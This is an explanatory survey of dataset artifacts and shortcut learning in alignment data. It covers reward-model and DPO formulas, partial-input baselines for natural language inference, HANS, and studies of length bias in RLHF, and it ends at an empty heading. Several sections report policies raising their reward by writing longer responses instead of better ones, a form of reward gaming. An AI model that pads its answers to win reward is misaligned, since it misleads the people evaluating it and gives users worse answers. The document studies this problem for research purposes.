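# Surface patterns in preference and safety data that models learn as shortcuts

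## How alignment data is built, and how a model can learn the wrong feature from it

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. It can then continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore train it further on smaller datasets that show how an assistant should behave, and many add a separate model that screens text for harmful content. Alignment data is the data used to train both models for these tasks.

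Alignment data contains unintended patterns. Longer answers may win more comparisons than short ones, refusals may all open with the same sentence, and harmful requests may share a vocabulary that harmless ones lack. A model can learn these patterns instead of the intended behaviour and still get much the same training scores.

### Who writes the data and who labels it

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with answers worth imitating, raising the probability of the words in those answers. People used to write the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts to train InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI. Stronger language models now write most such answers, though people still supply prompts and write answers to problems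 at the edge of what models can do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the open Tülu 3 recipe, which has about a million examples, most of them generated by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. A single model's verbal habit can therefore enter a very large number of examples.

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). Language models normally write both responses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for instance, the responses came either from a fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 or from a pool of other models. A person or another language model acting as judge then labels the pair. Human labellers often mark how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of five or eight points, and developers usually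 reduce this to a win or loss before training. A chosen response is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

Developers turn to judge models because they are cheaper than human labellers. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. A judge model needs written instructions, which can bias its labels. The prompt in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) asks Google's Gemini 3 Flash to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and "Depth and Detail", and the last criterion favours longer answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic labels are consistent but more biased. The rule is rough, since the same book traces some biases in preference data, such as a preference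 for flattery, to the human labellers. The leading laboratories have not made public how they mix the two sources.

Developers can build some preference pairs without a judge. They can pair a correct solution to a math problem with an incorrect one. They can also ask a model for a poem twice, adding an instruction to begin every sentence with "g" only the first time, and mark the first poem as chosen. Any other difference the instruction causes then also separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

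Texts labelled harmful or harmless train safety classifiers, also called guard models. Developers obtain the labels in several ways:

- Human annotation. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators saw only the raw prompt and placed it on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. They used their own judgement for the two middle points, and the researchers then collapsed the scale to two labels.
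- Annotation by a model. *DT-Guard* (2026) pooled 1.9 million samples from six safety domains. The language model GLM-5.1 wrote out its reasoning, the user's intent, a risk category and a safety label for each sample, and a split vote turned the label into "borderline".
- Generation from written rules. For *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a document of 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories guided the production of about 1.26 million prompts, so that the label existed before the text did.

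*HaloGuard 1.0* points out that a collected dataset reflects its source's phrasing and labelling policy, and that freely generated prompts tend to be cleaner and more uniform than those real users type.

### From pairs to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

A reward model turns preference pairs into a score for a single response. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response, y⁻ for the rejected one and r(x, y) for the score. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between two items:

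P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp r(x, y⁺) / [exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)] = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss small on average:

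reward-model loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss does not account for why a response was chosen, so any property of the text that raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's more often than not will lower the loss.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy, to produce responses with high scores:

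maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The average is over prompts x from a dataset and responses y from the policy π, where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x. The reference policy π₀ is normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

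This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their point of departure:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Because β divides the reward, a small β turns a slight difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

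Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs the same formula backwards. If a reward determines a policy, a policy also implies a reward, namely β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one response is compared with another, which leaves a loss with no separate reward model in it:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

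Training on this loss makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy's implied reward still ranks incorrectly. The policy learns unintended patterns directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model that developers could inspect.

### Artifacts, shortcuts and harm

A dataset artifact is a pattern that helps predict the label but comes from how people or programs made the dataset, not from what the label is about. For example, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports that in many public safety datasets, the words alone are enough to tell whether a text is labeled harmful. Researchers had found the same problem years earlier in natural language inference, where half of the input was often enough to guess the label.

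A shortcut is a rule that a model has learned from an artifact. It works on the training data and fails where the artifact is absent or reversed. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example, in which a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon was in one of the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the location and ignored the shape. A test set drawn at random from the same source as the training data could not have exposed this, because it would contain the same artifact.

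Discussions of such cases often merge three claims that need different evidence: the data contains a regularity, a trained model relies on it, and this reliance causes harm.

Counting can establish a regularity in the data without a trained model, but showing that a model relies on it requires testing that model. The most direct test changes the feature while holding the content fixed. Statistical evidence is weaker but can cover more features at once. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two human preference datasets, so that every pair was in some training subsets and not in others. They then used regression to find which features of a pair were associated with correct predictions. In a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which model had written the answer.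 The reward model is never given that name, so it must be picking up traces of style. The regressions explained between a third and two thirds of the variation, which is good evidence of reliance but doesn't isolate any one cause.

Some reliance on a feature is reasonable, because an ideal classifier would also use a feature that carries information nothing else in the text supplies. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore count only reliance beyond that of an optimal classifier as bias. The amount of reliance also depends on which responses are used to measure it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, stress that a figure from a fixed set of test responses may not hold for the responses a policy produces after training.

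Whether it is harmful for a model to learn a feature depends on what people want from the answer. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if changing it, with the prompt and all other features fixed, does not change the response's true value. Length is hard to classify under this definition because the extra length may come from a step the reader needed. Preference data alone cannot show whether a feature is spurious, because many different reward functions explain the same choices, and collecting more choices of the same kind does not distinguish between them.

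### A worked example

A reward model can learn to favour length from a data set in which the longer response wins 60 of 100 preference pairs. Real preference data also favours longer responses. If the model's only feature, "is longer", adds w points to a response's score, the model predicts that the longer response wins with probability σ(w). The average loss is smallest when this prediction matches the observed share, so σ(w) = 0.6 and w = ln(60/40) = 0.405. This weight lowers the average loss from ln 2 = 0.693 at w = 0 to −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673. The reduction is only 3 per cent, but it is enough to determine the weight.

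If a policy has one long and one short answer available for each prompt and starts by giving each half the time, training it on this reward multiplies the odds of the long answer by exp(0.405/β), according to the formula for the best policy. With β = 1, the factor is 1.5, and the policy gives the long answer 60 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the share rises to 98 per cent. The factor is the same for every prompt because the reward contains no information about which prompts need detail.

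Assume also that the labellers judged every pair correctly, so the short answer was better for 40 of the prompts. With β = 0.1, the policy now gives the short answer to those prompts less than 2 per cent of the time, down from 50 per cent. Over all 100 prompts, the share of preferred answers still rises from 50 per cent to just under 60. An evaluation that reports only the average would therefore show an improvement and hide the decline on those 40 prompts. DPO doesn't avoid this problem, because a policy that could change only the length of its answers would reach its lowest DPO loss at exactly the same odds.

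### Why training tends to find simple features first

A better reward model would have a feature for whether the prompt needs a long answer. Gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, is slow to find such features when a cruder one is available. In the example, each pair initially pushes the length weight by 0.5 towards its own label. With 60 pairs pushing one way and 40 the other, the net push is 10. A feature that occurs in only five pairs but points to the right answer every time gets a net push of 2.5, so the length weight starts out moving four times as fast.

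The strength of a spurious feature also affects whether a model learns it. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a spurious feature dominates early learning in a simple linear model when s(2α − 1) > c. Here s is the strength of the spurious feature in the input, c is the strength of the feature that truly defines the label, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At α = 0.6, the spurious feature must be more than five times as strong as the one that defines the label. That is a demanding condition, but text contains many strong surface signals. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) lists specific words, sentence templates and stylistic cues among the features that can lower a language model's loss without deeper understanding.

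Networks with nonlinear units favour easily extracted features more than linear models do. Hermann and colleagues tested this with one feature that matched the label in 85 per cent of cases and another that matched it in 90. When they made the less predictive feature's signal 64 times larger than the other's, networks relied on it far more than an optimal classifier would. Purely linear models showed little of this bias. In the experiments of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), where all features predicted the label equally well, networks used only the simplest one.

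This is a tendency, and it depends on the training method. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that ordinary gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, whereas Muon, a newer and faster optimizer, learns them all together. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and added a pixel that also revealed the class. Gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright. Learning the strongest feature first therefore protects against a shortcut when the shortcut is the weaker signal. *Position* (2026) raises the separate possibility that networks favour patterns because they are frequent, and that frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple. The two accounts are hard to tell apart for answer length or a stock opening phrase, since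 such features are both simple and common.

More data helps in some cases. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule's description and the length of the description needed for the examples it gets wrong. The length rule in the worked example fails on 40 pairs in every 100, so each further batch adds errors to describe, and at some point a more complicated rule with fewer errors gives a shorter total description. More pairs of the same kind would not have this effect on a shortcut that fitted every pair, because it would leave no errors to describe.

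## Inference datasets whose labels could be guessed from half the input

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or could be true or false (neutral). If two dogs are running through a field, then there must be animals outdoors, the pets cannot be sitting on a couch, and some puppies could be running to catch a stick. Researchers used datasets of such pairs to develop a simple test for dataset artifacts, and argued over what it proves, before anyone applied similar word-only tests to safety data.

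### How crowd workers left traces

The Stanford dataset SNLI, from 2015, has about 570,000 pairs, and its premises are captions of Flickr photos. Crowd workers saw a caption and wrote three hypotheses for it: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. MultiNLI, a later dataset of similar size, used the same procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres.

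In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) inferred from the words associated with each label that workers who write many such sentences look for quick ways to do it. For entailment, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral hypotheses, they added an adjective or a purpose. For contradictions, they used negation or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. The same cues still turn up in recent analyses. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the phrase "nobody is" occurred only in contradictions.

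The length of a hypothesis was also a cue to its label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis had 9 words, while 60 per cent of entailed ones had 7 or fewer. An easy way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise, and 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others.

The instructions may have contributed, since the example with the two dogs comes from the SNLI guidelines, and its sample answers contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, all of which became cues in the finished data. The problem is in how the examples are distributed and doesn't make any single label wrong, so nobody would notice it by reading the examples one at a time.

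### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on the hypotheses alone. A classifier that sees only part of each example is called a partial-input baseline. If the hypotheses alone did not reveal the labels, this one should do no better than the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label. The classifier reached 67.0 per cent accuracy on SNLI, against 34.3 for the majority baseline, and 53.9 and 52.3 per cent on MultiNLI's two test sets, against about 35.

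In the same year Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets with a neural network and beat the majority baseline on six. The largest relative gains were on datasets where people had written hypotheses to fit a label. The network reached 69 per cent accuracy on SNLI, against a baseline of 34, and about 55 per cent on MultiNLI, against about 35. On the other four datasets, whose makers had produced the hypotheses in other ways, such as editing existing sentences by rule, the network did no better than the baseline.

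The remaining gains had different causes. The FN+ dataset contained sentences in which a program had replaced a word with a supposed paraphrase. Bad replacements often produced bad grammar, and the network seems to have learned to use this as a cue. Of 50 hypotheses that it correctly marked as entailed, 88 per cent were grammatical, compared with 20 per cent of 50 that it correctly marked as not entailed. The SPR dataset asked whether the participants in an event were sentient, which anyone can answer for "experts" or "the campaign" without a premise. A high partial-input score can therefore reflect ordinary knowledge of the world as well as artifacts.

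To test how much models that read both sentences depended on such cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into easy examples, which fastText had got right from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three such models scored 93.4 per cent on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7 per cent on the hard part. On MultiNLI the figures were 87.6 and 64.1. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, and a model that gets 73 per cent of them right must be making considerable use of the premise.

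### Word overlap and the HANS test set

A cue can also lie in the relation between the two sentences. If every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, entailment is a good bet: the MultiNLI training set has 2,158 pairs that fit this rule and 261 that break it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS around three versions of the rule, each of which fails in simple cases:

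- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence made from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit in it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

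HANS has 30,000 examples generated from templates, and the rules give the right answer for only half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. One was BERT, then one of the strongest language models, which scored 84 per cent on MultiNLI's own test set. All four nearly always answered "entailment". On the examples where that was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. BERT scored 0 per cent on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

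Difficulty alone does not explain this. On a sample of HANS, crowd workers averaged 76 per cent and linguists averaged 97, and the crowd workers made about as many mistakes on each half. HANS also gives much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the easy and hard split does, because its templates keep the word overlap while changing the answer.

The researchers then added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, about 8 per cent of its original size. The retrained models generally did very well on HANS, and BERT's score on MultiNLI did not fall. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data, the models improved on only some of those types. After training on added data in which no passive premise entailed its hypothesis, BERT got every entailed passive example wrong. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that passive premises do not entail their hypotheses.

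### Inference data written by language models

Artifacts also appear when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral each write hypotheses for about a third of the SNLI training premises, using the instructions given to the SNLI workers. A BERT classifier given only these hypotheses reached 86 to 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 72 per cent on the human-written ones.

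The models repeated themselves far more than people had. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote. Some of the words that revealed the label came from the prompt, including "couch" in Mistral's contradictions. Others matched human habits, such as using general words in entailments and negation in contradictions. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88 per cent) than on new human ones (72 per cent). *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), which covers the same experiment, adds that an opening "There" indicated entailment in the model-written data but not in SNLI.

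Each model wrote its whole dataset from one prompt, with no filtering for variety, so a more careful developer could do better. Still, the results show that correct labels don't prevent a model from guessing them from the hypothesis alone. The two researchers agreed with 94 per cent of GPT-4's labels in a sample, slightly more than for SNLI, yet GPT-4's hypotheses were the easiest of all to classify without the premise.

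### Limits of the partial-input baseline

A low partial-input score does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding code words to SNLI, one in each premise and one in each hypothesis. Every code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so one code word alone does not help predict the label. But each pair of code words occurs with only one label, so a model that sees both sentences can score 100 per cent without understanding either.

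They also found a natural example. A BERT classifier got 70.1 per cent of SNLI right from the hypothesis alone, and 74.6 per cent when it also saw the last noun of the premise. The noun corrected 15 per cent of the examples it had got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". A person would see no contradiction between the two, but children in SNLI who face a camera tend to be smiling. A hypothesis-only test would also miss the overlap rules in HANS, because they too depend on the premise.

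Dataset builders still use the hypothesis-only test as evidence that their data is sound. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that models given only the hypothesis scored 21 to 29 per cent, below the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing, and concludes that the data is robust against simple artifacts. The result is evidence against cues in the hypothesis that the tested models could use, but it does not rule out cues that depend on both the premise and the hypothesis.

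A high score also doesn't show that a model given the full input uses the cue. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, chose SNLI examples that a classifier had solved without the premise or by matching words and short phrases. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise placed her in a green field, and the new one placed her in the Sahara.

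RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was trained on ordinary SNLI data. It got between 76 and 90 per cent of the edited examples right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42 per cent when a neutral pair became an entailment. It averaged 73 per cent, compared with 91 per cent on the normal test set. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that the model uses the premise, and for most examples it clearly does. Shortcuts could still explain part of the 18-point drop, or the edited sentences may be harder.

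### Whether every predictive word is suspect

Both sides of this debate assume that one can tell an artifact from a legitimate clue. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a strict rule that treats every correlation between a single word and a label in a language-understanding task as spurious. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but negation or sarcasm can reverse it, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. By this rule, each word in an ideal dataset would occur equally often with every label.

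They also modelled how real datasets depart from this ideal. Suppose that a task has two labels, and that an annotator who thinks of an example with word x and label 0 discards it with probability r and starts again. Among the examples with x that remain, the share with label 1 is

P(label 1 | x) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 the share is one half, and with r = 0.5 it is two thirds. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share unchanged and only makes the bias easier to detect. To test for it, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share p̂ of a label among n occurrences of a word with the share p₀ expected by chance:

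z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

For SNLI, p₀ is one third. A word that occurs 30 times and goes with one label half the time has a z of only 1.9, while one that occurs 100,000 times and goes with one label 35 per cent of the time has a z of 11. After a correction for testing 28,000 words, the threshold is about 5, so only the common word counts as an artifact. The test picked out even words such as "for" and "to", which appear disproportionately with the neutral label.

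Models respond to such words, at least in isolation. When a model trained on SNLI received only one word as input, the 50 words most strongly tied to a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than the 50 words least tied to it. Gardner and colleagues caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the word in a sentence.

The main objection is that the definition treats very different correlations as the same. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a dataset whose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the first correlation is spurious in the causal sense, which Lamparth and colleagues also use for reward models.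 Distinguishing the two requires knowledge of the task, because word counts alone cannot separate them. Eisenstein admits that the causal test does not settle every case. Removing "not" usually changes the meaning, so the test does not classify this word, the best-known cue in inference data, as spurious.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that the ideal of a balanced dataset is out of reach and perhaps undesirable. For example, a dataset might contain four reviews: "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but each phrase would then have to appear with both labels, leaving nothing to learn. They add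 that readers need default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, because most texts leave much of their context unstated.

The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful clue for someone who only wants to sort reviews, but object to it in a test of language understanding. Their statistic works well for finding candidate shortcuts, but someone still has to decide which ones matter.

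### Early remedies

Gururangan and colleagues doubted that filtering out examples whose labels can be guessed from half the input would solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word only in the other two classes, which creates a new artifact. Filtering may also have to be repeated as models get stronger. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset about everyday situations, used wrong answers selected to fool a set of simple classifiers. The best model at its release scored 59 per cent, but BERT soon reached 86 per cent.

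Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, measured what filtering achieves. They collected phrases that pointed to one label at least 80 per cent of the time and removed the training examples that contained them, which left about two thirds of SNLI. They also tried adversarial training, in which a second classifier tries to predict the label from the network's internal representation of the hypothesis. The main network then minimises

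main loss − γ · (second classifier's loss)

so it learns to solve the task while making the second classifier fail, and γ sets how much the latter counts. The table gives accuracy on SNLI for one network, InferSent. In the easy examples all such phrases point to the right label, and in the hard ones all point to a wrong label.

| Training method | All examples | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged data | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
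| Filtered data | 82.9 | 90.4 | 60.0 |
| Adversarial training | 81.6 | 92.5 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial training with adjusted example weights | 80.9 | 78.2 | 67.3 |

The first two remedies narrowed the gap mostly by lowering accuracy on easy examples. With only 327 hard examples, a gain of one point amounts to three or four more correct answers. Adjusting the weights so that the main network learned more from examples without giveaway phrases did improve accuracy on hard examples, but lowered it by 19 points on easy ones. Stricter filtering, with a threshold of 50 per cent, left only 4 per cent of the data and reduced accuracy on hard examples to 56.0 per cent. A network trained on a random sample of the same size still learned the cues, scoring 93.8 per cent on easy examples and 48.7 per cent on hard ones.

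Editing examples is an alternative to deleting them. Gardner and colleagues calculated that, under strong assumptions, edits remove single-word artifacts only if they change the label about half the time. Editing removed nearly all the artifacts from a set of yes/no questions, where the edits changed the label at close to that rate. The artifacts remained about as common in a set of film reviews, where every edit reversed the label.

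These remedies need to be judged on a test set without the same artifacts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization*, gave each training example a weight of roughly 1/P(label | hypothesis), so that examples with easily guessed labels counted for less. With a mild version of this weighting, a model trained on MultiNLI fell from 76.2 to 71.5 per cent on MultiNLI but rose from 41.2 to 48.8 per cent on JOCI, a dataset where MultiNLI's cues predict the wrong labels. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), which also reduces the weight of examples that a hypothesis-only model can solve, reported a gain of 0.2 points on SNLI. The same cues predict labels in SNLI's training and test sets, so we can't tell from that gain whether the model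 relies on them any less.

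## Response length in human preference data

Length helps predict some labels in SNLI, and it also helps predict the winner in preference data, where the longer response wins somewhat more than half of the comparisons. Length matters more in preference data because a policy can easily raise its reward by writing more. Researchers had noticed that responses grew longer during RLHF, but mostly dismissed this as a quirk of the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length.

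### How much of the reward gain is length

They used three datasets with different kinds of labels:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, with labels from human annotators.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as chosen.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies from a language model, which wrote the rejected replies under instructions such as to be unhelpful.

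For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then a policy, both starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the WebGPT policy gave a one-sentence answer before PPO and a seven-sentence answer afterwards. The longer answer touched on medical conditions and lifestyle changes and concluded that staying in bed was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

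To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses from before and after PPO by length, in bins 20 tokens wide. Better responses of the same length raise the average reward within a bin, while responses that only get longer move into bins with higher rewards and leave the averages unchanged. The within-bin gain was 2 per cent of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack, so longer responses accounted for about 98, 73 and 47 per cent.

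The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few responses from before PPO were similar in length to those from after it. A second run with a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and its within-bin share was 15 per cent. On Stack, length may have contributed less because responses were already close to the 256-token limit when PPO began.

### A reward based on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what a response says:

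reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The reward is highest when the response has exactly L tokens, where L is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared each method's responses with those of the starting model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
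| PPO with the trained reward model | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| PPO with the length formula | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53 | 58 | 51 |
| Longest of eight responses from the starting model | 48 | 57 | 52 |

The length formula did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. Any preference the simulated annotators have for long responses doesn't fully explain this result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the methods in the last two rows produced longer responses than the length formula with a KL penalty, yet won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy adds description to reach the target length. Some of the gain may therefore reflect better responses. Even so, a win rate of 58 per cent is poor evidence that a policy has learned what the labellers valued, since a policy trained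 without their labels can match it.

### From a slight skew to a strong one

The three datasets also show how the preference for length changes between the data, the reward model and the policy.

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Growth in average response length during PPO | 130% | 27% | 59% |

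These rows are in different units, but the first can be converted to correlations. If the longer response wins a share p of the pairs, the correlation between being longer and winning is 2p − 1. That gives 0.11, 0.19 and 0.26, far below the correlations in the second row. Part of the difference is expected, since a win-or-lose label is a much noisier measure than a reward score.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for a fairer comparison. It uses Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, in which people compared replies from an AI assistant. They chose the longer response in 58 per cent of the test pairs. A standard reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B ranked 81 per cent of those longer-response wins correctly, but only 57 per cent of the pairs in which the shorter response had won. It therefore scored the longer response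 higher in about 65 per cent of all pairs. The same calculation gives about 69 per cent for a second reward model, built on Gemma 2 9B. On this measure, the reward models only moderately exaggerated the labellers' preference for longer responses.

The size of the length skew in preference data is a poor predictor of how strongly a reward model will favour length. WebGPT had the weakest skew, yet its reward model's scores had the strongest correlation with length, and its policy's responses grew the most. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model ranked every training pair over several passes through the data. Confidence stayed close to zero for most pairs, which means the model learned little from them. The confident predictions mostly favoured the longer response, as did the great majority of the confident mistakes. The WebGPT reward model was also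 the least accurate, at 61.5 per cent on held-out pairs. Reward models seem to rely mainly on length when they can learn little else from the data.

The largest increase in length can come during policy training. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the helpful-and-harmless data. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens, 5 per cent more than the 75.7 for rejected ones. The trained policy's responses were about twice as long, and most of the growth came in the first tenth of the first pass through the data. Smaller values of β gave longer responses, which is consistent with the formula for the optimal policy.

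Park and colleagues also calculated the reward implied by the DPO policy. This reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of its variation on the policy's own responses. A check on held-out preference pairs would therefore have missed the problem. The data may not be the only cause. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length, and reports that a modified version shortened responses by 10 to 40 per cent.

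Growth in response length varies between models trained on the same data. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train three models of about 7 billion parameters on the helpful-and-harmless data. Responses grew by 34 per cent for Alpaca, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, by 7 per cent for Llama and by 2 per cent for BLOOMZ. Yet the correlation between length and reward was highest for BLOOMZ (0.39) and lowest for Alpaca (0.18), so a stronger length bias in the reward model does not always produce a wordier policy.

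RLHF does not always make responses longer. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model only on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO did not lengthen the responses. This is evidence that PPO itself does not cause the growth in length. Short responses, such as refusals, are often harmless.

### Attempts to remove the preference

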